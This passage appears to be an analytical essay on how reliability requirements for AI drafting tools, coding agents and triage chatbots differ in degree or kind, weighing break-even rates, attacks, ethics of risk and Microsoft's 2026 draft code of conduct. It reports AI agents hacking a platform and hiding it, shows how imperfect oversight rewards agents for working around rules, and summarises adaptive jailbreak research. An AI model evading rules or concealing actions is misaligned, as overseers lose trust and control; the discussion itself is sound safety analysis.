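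Making a model recommend emergency care more readily reduces missed emergencies but increases false alarms. If the model can't meet both limits however the operator adjusts its instructions, it isn't good enough. Two of the models that Cai and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.8-MAX, recommended emergency care for every emergency and for no other case, so meeting both limits may be possible, though 50 vignettes are far too few to prove it.

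Smaller triage errors, such as needless doctor's appointments, need their own limit. In nonurgent cases, 65 percent of ChatGPT Health's responses recommended more urgent care than the patient needed, but none recommended going to an emergency department. It would therefore meet a limit on needless emergency visits for these cases while still sending many people to a doctor when they could have stayed at home.

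The crisis line banner also needs a separate limit. A needless banner does very little harm, so an operator can accept many of them in return for almost never omitting one when a user mentions suicide. Needless banners should still be limited, because clinicians who see too many irrelevant alerts start to override them, and users may start to ignore banners in the same way.

### What medical regulators require

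Regulators decide how to treat a triage chatbot based mostly on its maker's stated purpose for it. In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that supports medical decisions from regulation as a medical device, but only if it advises health professionals, so a chatbot that advises patients about their own illness doesn't qualify. In the European Union, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs an outside assessment before sale, with stricter rules if a wrong decision could cause death. A chatbot whose maker describes it as a source of general health information can fall outside both systems, and neither system sets a maximum rate of missed emergencies.

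Ramaswamy and colleagues object that such chatbots work as triage tools despite their disclaimers, because millions of people use them that way. They propose requiring makers to show before release that their products handle emergencies safely, in an evaluation like those for medical devices. The dispute over their study shows how hard that evaluation would be to design. A regulator would have to choose the emergencies, decide whether advice to be seen the same day is good enough, and let the chatbot ask questions before grading its answer.

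## Do the requirements differ in kind or only in degree?

On the simplest view, drafting, coding and triage all need the same kind of standard, set at different levels. Every use has a break-even rate, which rises towards 100 percent as the loss per failure grows but stays below it as long as that loss is finite, so no use requires a perfect model. Rabanser and colleagues give a range of 99.9 to 99.999 percent for autonomous agents in high-stakes work, which is still below 100. A help desk could use the same standard with a lower threshold.

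The rival view is that some requirements differ in kind. One test is whether changing a number would turn one requirement into the other. "Follow the house style in 70 percent of letters" and "follow it in 99.9 percent" differ only in degree by this test. Changing the percentage can't turn either of them into "no patient's yearly risk of death may rise by more than one in a million", which concerns a different quantity, or "the agent's account can't delete live data", which depends on a different mechanism. There are five main arguments that high-stakes uses need requirements like the last two.

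### Nobody to catch the error

The fourth recommendation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* is that requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy.

1. When an AI assists a person, the person reviews its output before it takes effect.
2. The review stops many failures, so a bad suggestion is usually just annoying.
3. When an AI acts alone, its output is the final action.
4. Therefore a failure rate that is fine for an assistant can rule out an autonomous system.

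Rabanser and colleagues think an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They also say coding assistants have been widely adopted despite imperfect reliability because humans review their work.

Their wording doesn't make clear whether they see a difference in kind. The paper says requirements "scale" with autonomy, and their blog post allows an assistant a reliability "discount" if its work is reviewed. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard summary goes further, saying that requirements "differ fundamentally by use case".

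The arithmetic supports a difference only in degree, because removing the reviewer is the same as setting the detection rate to zero. A model that needs 95 percent compliance when its reviewer catches 80 percent of violations needs 99 percent without a reviewer to let through the same number of violations. Many systems also fall between reviewed and unreviewed. A developer who approves every action without reading it is officially a reviewer but catches almost no violations.

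The third premise is too strong if it means that nobody can undo an autonomous agent's mistakes. Whether a mistake can be undone depends more on the action than on who reviewed it. A manager can overrule a chatbot that wrongly refused a refund, and the owner of a coding agent can throw away its work if the agent worked on a copy of the project. But nobody can take back an email that the recipient has read, even if three people approved it.

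Autonomy also makes it more valuable for an agent to know when to hand a task to a person. Suppose an agent would fail 10 tasks in 100, and it hands over 15. If those 15 include nine of the ten failures, the agent fails only one of the 85 tasks it keeps, or 1.2 percent. If it picks the 15 at random, 10 percent of the remaining tasks still go wrong. The two agents have the same success rate before handovers, but only the first might be fit to work alone. A supporter of the degree view can reply that the buyer should measure the failure rate after handovers, and that seems right.

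Drafting is an exception, because users sometimes want inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be poorly suited to its job. Users still want the tool to follow their instructions consistently, though. A novelist who asks for five synopses under 300 words wants five different synopses, all under 300 words.

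### Catastrophes in the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon", meaning the worst ones are rare and an average hides them. They argue that an average lets good results offset bad ones, but ordinary good results can't make up for some harms, so safety should be a hard constraint.

If safety were a fourth equal part of the score, a fall in safety from 1.00 to 0.99 would lower the overall score by 0.0025, and a rise of 0.01 in consistency would cancel it out. Yet the fall could mean that the agent now wipes a database in one of every 100 tasks.

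Their safety score has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it depends on the violation rate multiplied by the average severity. Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium ones as 0.5 and high ones as 1. An agent that does something disastrous in 1 percent of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent. If a company's only requirement were that this score not fall, it could accept an update that added one disaster for every four minor violations it removed.

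The separation may also be temporary. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues say they report safety separately because they are still working out how to measure it. In the paper, they say they plan to look for a principled way to add it to the overall score.

The best reply to the argument for a separate constraint is that an average hides severe failures only when it gives them too little weight. If a deleted database costs $100,000 and a misplaced heading costs $5, an average in dollars doesn't hide the deletion. Counting every loss at its full cost raises the break-even rate and makes a separate constraint unnecessary.

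This reply fails when the owner can't survive the loss. Suppose a small firm earns $200 from each job it gives an agent, but one job in 1,000 causes a $100,000 loss that bankrupts the firm. The average job still earns about $100, so the agent passes the break-even test. But the firm has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 jobs. To keep the risk of bankruptcy below 1 percent over those jobs, such a loss can occur in no more than about one in 100,000 jobs.

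The firm should therefore set a limit on the probability of at least one disaster over the whole period, which the average result per job doesn't show. It shouldn't loosen that limit however much ordinary profits rise, but the requirement is still a numerical threshold.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

A compliance rate measured in ordinary use sets no upper limit on the rate of violations under attack, because it is an average over the requests that ordinary users send. An attacker looks for a request that works and can then send it again. If a model breaks its rule on one ordinary request in a million, an attacker who finds that request could get a violation every time.

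The search can be simple. If each new attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 5,000 attempts will include at least one success 99.3 percent of the time, and a program can send that many messages overnight.

Skilled attackers do much better than that. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against hidden instructions and jailbreaks, which are messages that trick a model into breaking its rules. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Rabanser and colleagues did not study attacks. Their robustness scores cover only accidental faults and natural variation in wording, so a high score is no evidence that an agent would resist an attacker.

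A supporter of the degree view can reply that attackers have limited time and money, so attacks succeed at some rate too. Safes are rated by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools. A company could similarly require that a skilled team with a week and $10,000 succeed in no more than one attempt in 100.

Such a requirement can be expressed as a number, but the number measures how much effort an attack takes, and a company can't meet it by setting a stricter rate for ordinary use. The number also goes out of date quickly, because one published attack can save every later attacker the week of work. Attacks also become more frequent when they work better, because attackers go where they expect to succeed, whereas the number of heart attacks doesn't depend on how well a chatbot recognises them.

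For a valuable target, it is usually safer to assume that some attack will work and to limit what the model can then do. This requires changing how the system is protected as well as how its reliability is measured.

The argument doesn't put medicine in one category and office work in another. A drafting assistant that reads incoming email and can send replies gives an attacker a way to get confidential information, while a patient who asks a triage chatbot about their own chest pain has little reason to trick it.

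### Rates too low to test

A limit is little use if nobody can show that a system meets it, and some limits are so low that no company could afford enough trials to do so. Showing that a coding agent meets a limit of one in a million would cost $36 million at the $12 per trial assumed earlier. According to this argument, the requirement must therefore apply to the system's design, such as which permissions the agent is denied or whether a second safeguard would also have to fail before anyone got hurt.

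One reply is that the company still wants a low rate, and design is only a way to achieve it. The evidence has changed, but testing also gets cheaper. At 12 cents per trial, the same test would cost $360,000, which a large company might well pay. It would be odd if a difference in kind disappeared because computing got cheaper.

The reply is right that the two requirements serve the same goal, but the people who write contracts and regulations need requirements they can check, and checking these two takes different work. An engineer can look up an account's permissions in a few minutes, and the answer doesn't depend on which model uses the account or what users ask it. Checking a violation rate takes thousands of trials, and the company has to repeat them when the model changes.

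Design can't always make up for an unreliable model, however. No permission setting can stop a triage chatbot from misjudging symptoms, because giving medical advice is its job. Its maker could add a fixed rule that sends everyone with chest pain to an emergency department, but each rule like this increases over-triage. If the tolerable rate of missed emergencies is too low to confirm by testing, the operator can involve a clinician, gather evidence slowly through a small release, or keep the product off the market. The argument is therefore much more useful for coding agents than for triage, where the stakes are higher.

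### Small gains for many and a grave risk for one

The break-even formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues against doing this with a well-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do so at once, however many people are watching, because no individual viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's.

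Applied to AI, the argument has three premises. The first is that small benefits to many people can't justify a grave harm to one. The second is that the people a system harms may get nothing from it and may never have agreed to the risk. The third is that a break-even rate offsets their losses with everybody else's gains. If all three are true, showing that total benefits exceed total harms isn't enough to show that a violation rate is acceptable.

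Suppose a drafting assistant saves ten million people one minute each per day, but once a year it puts a woman's new address in a letter to the violent husband she has left. At 50 cents a minute, the time saved is worth about $1.8 billion a year. A total of the benefits and harms would favour the assistant even if it made this mistake a hundred times a year.

In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross rejects the first premise. He argues that people already accept such exchanges, for example when they oppose a lower speed limit as inconvenient even though it would save lives. If that is permissible, enough small conveniences can outweigh a death.

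Other philosophers think the important difference is between harm and risk. Jones is already suffering, but nobody knows beforehand who will die because of a speed limit. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick argues that a policy should be justifiable to each person in light of that person's prospects at the time of the decision. A vaccine might protect every child from a deadly disease but carry a one-in-a-million risk of killing each child who receives it. Vaccination is then in each child's interest, even if it is almost certain to kill a few children in a large country.

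In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson starts from the premise that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can override that right. He considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Both approaches permit some risk, but they compare each person's risk with that same person's benefit, which can lead to a different conclusion from adding up risks and benefits across everyone. The triage chatbot considered earlier reduced the share of emergencies that went without care, but doubled the risk for people who would otherwise have called a nurse. Judged by the total, it should be released, but those people could reasonably object.

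When people are judged by their prospects, risks look equal as long as nobody knows who is more exposed. A company that never checks whether its chatbot does worse with Welsh speakers can say that all its users share the risk, but it could no longer say so if it checked and found a difference. To avoid rewarding ignorance, the comparison should use the differences in risk that the company could reasonably have discovered.

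Requiring consent for every risk would go too far. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treats rights as limits on what people may do to others, whatever the total benefit. He asks how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. If any probability were enough, driving past a stranger would require their consent.

### Absolute rules have failure rates too

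Nozick's question leads to the main objection to a difference in kind, which is that the people and machines carrying out an absolute rule can always fail. An administrator can give an agent the wrong permission, and a filter can miss a command it should block. "Never delete live data" therefore has a failure rate, even if no one states what it is.

Uncertainty makes the problem worse, as Frank Jackson and Michael Smith show in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Someone who believes that a kind of act is always wrong often can't be sure whether a particular action is of that kind, so they need some probability above which they won't take the chance. But several actions can each fall below that probability and together exceed it. Suppose an agent may run a command if the chance that it destroys live data is no more than one in 1,000. If it runs 1,000 commands that each carry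 that risk independently, it has a 63 percent chance of destroying live data, a risk the rule would forbid in a single command.

Requiring zero misses can also keep a useful tool from people who need it. On the earlier assumptions, a million people who would otherwise ask nobody about their symptoms have 20,000 emergencies a year. They stay at home in 20 percent of them, and 1 percent of those who stay at home die as a result, which makes 40 deaths. If they all followed the advice of a chatbot that missed 0.5 percent of emergencies, one would die. A regulator who insisted on no misses would block the chatbot, and 39 more people would die each year than if it were allowed. Strict limits above zero can have the same effect. A chatbot that missed 5 percent of emergencies would fail the 0.5 percent limit derived earlier, but it would still prevent 30 of the 40 deaths.

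The objection shows that compliance with absolute rules needs to be measured, but not that those rules should be weighed against benefits like any other consideration. Every country has a murder rate, but no country treats that rate as a number of murders it permits. The law is absolute in the sense that nobody can earn permission to kill by doing enough good elsewhere. A company can treat data deletion the same way. It can refuse to accept more deletions in return for faster work, and still count the deletions and decide how many would make it withdraw the agent.

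Very low limits also do less harm when doing nothing is safe. If a coding agent has no permission to delete a database, a person can delete it later, and the company loses perhaps an hour. But a triage chatbot that refuses to comment on a patient's chest pain may do as much harm as one that tells the patient to wait.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the models would never resist correction or shutdown and would have to treat any violation of the code as a failure. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

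Сизов (2026) explains in *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* that Microsoft's code for its AI models takes priority over users' preferences and individual tasks. The code includes "absolute constraints" against cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and deepfakes. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the company would take public comments for six weeks and then use the code to train its models. He said the discussion was urgent because about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July and had at times tried to hide what they had done.

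The code changes what counts as a success. Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 tasks. One completes 950 but works around a rule in 50 of them, while the other completes 900 and reports that it couldn't do the rest within the rules. By the usual measure, the first agent succeeds 95 percent of the time and the second 90 percent. Under Microsoft's rule, both have 900 successes, and the first also has 50 violations. Raising the required success rate from 90 to 95 percent by the usual measure would exclude only the agent that followed the rules.

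Counting a violation as a failure may not be enough to prevent it, though. Suppose a training program gives a model one point for a success and none for a failure, and catches a share d of violations. If the model can't finish a task within the rules, it gets nothing by stopping. By working around them, it gets a point whenever the program misses the violation. Stopping scores better only if a detected violation costs x points, where

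(1 − d) − d × x < 0, or x > (1 − d) / d.

The penalty must be more than 0.11 points if the program catches 90 percent of violations, and more than 1 point if it catches half. A developer who trains a model this way therefore has to set a finite penalty for breaking a rule that is supposed to be absolute. The model may still learn the rule very well, but calling the rule absolute doesn't make the model follow it perfectly.

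Some of the constraints also require judgement. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command* that the code separates defensive security research from operational attack capability. A request to prove that a software flaw is exploitable could come from an attacker or from someone trying to fix the flaw. A model that refuses more of these requests helps fewer attackers but also fewer defenders. An absolute ban on cyberattacks therefore needs two measured error rates, much like triage: how often the model helps attackers and how often it refuses defenders.

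Failing the task is most acceptable for coding agents, since a person can usually finish the job. It is also acceptable for a drafting assistant that isn't allowed to disclose a client's name, because the assistant can leave a gap for the user to fill. For triage, the rule has to specify what the chatbot should do when it can't answer, such as referring the patient to a nurse or an emergency department. Otherwise the chatbot could obey the rule and give no advice to a patient who is having a heart attack.

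The draft is a good example of a hard constraint, because completing more tasks can't make up for breaking the rules. But if Microsoft only trained its models on the code, compliance would still depend on the models choosing to obey. Withholding permissions would protect against a model that had learned the code badly.

### What each argument establishes

Four of the five arguments support more than a higher compliance rate.

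| Argument | What it shows | What a company should require |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | A higher number | A low enough failure rate after any review or handover |
| Rare catastrophes | A different quantity | A limit on the chance of any disaster over a year |
| Attackers | A different quantity, and often a different mechanism | Resistance to a stated amount of effort, and limits on what a deceived model can do |
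| Rates too low to test | A different mechanism | A safeguard that engineers can inspect |
| Grave risk to one person | A different quantity | A limit on each person's risk, compared with that person's own benefit |

No single compliance rate, however high, can replace all of these requirements. A coding agent could follow 99.999 percent of its instructions and still be easy for an attacker to control, or expose one group of people to most of the risk. The degree view is therefore mistaken, although it is right that each of the requirements leaves some chance of failure.

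The differences in kind are between requirements within each product, rather than between products. A drafting assistant needs to follow tone instructions only at a modest rate, but if it handles confidential files, its owner should restrict which ones it can open. Similarly, a coding agent needs only a modest rate for style rules, but its access to live data should be restricted. In triage, the crisis line needs an enforced rule, while recognizing emergencies needs a measured rate, with a limit based on the risk to each patient.
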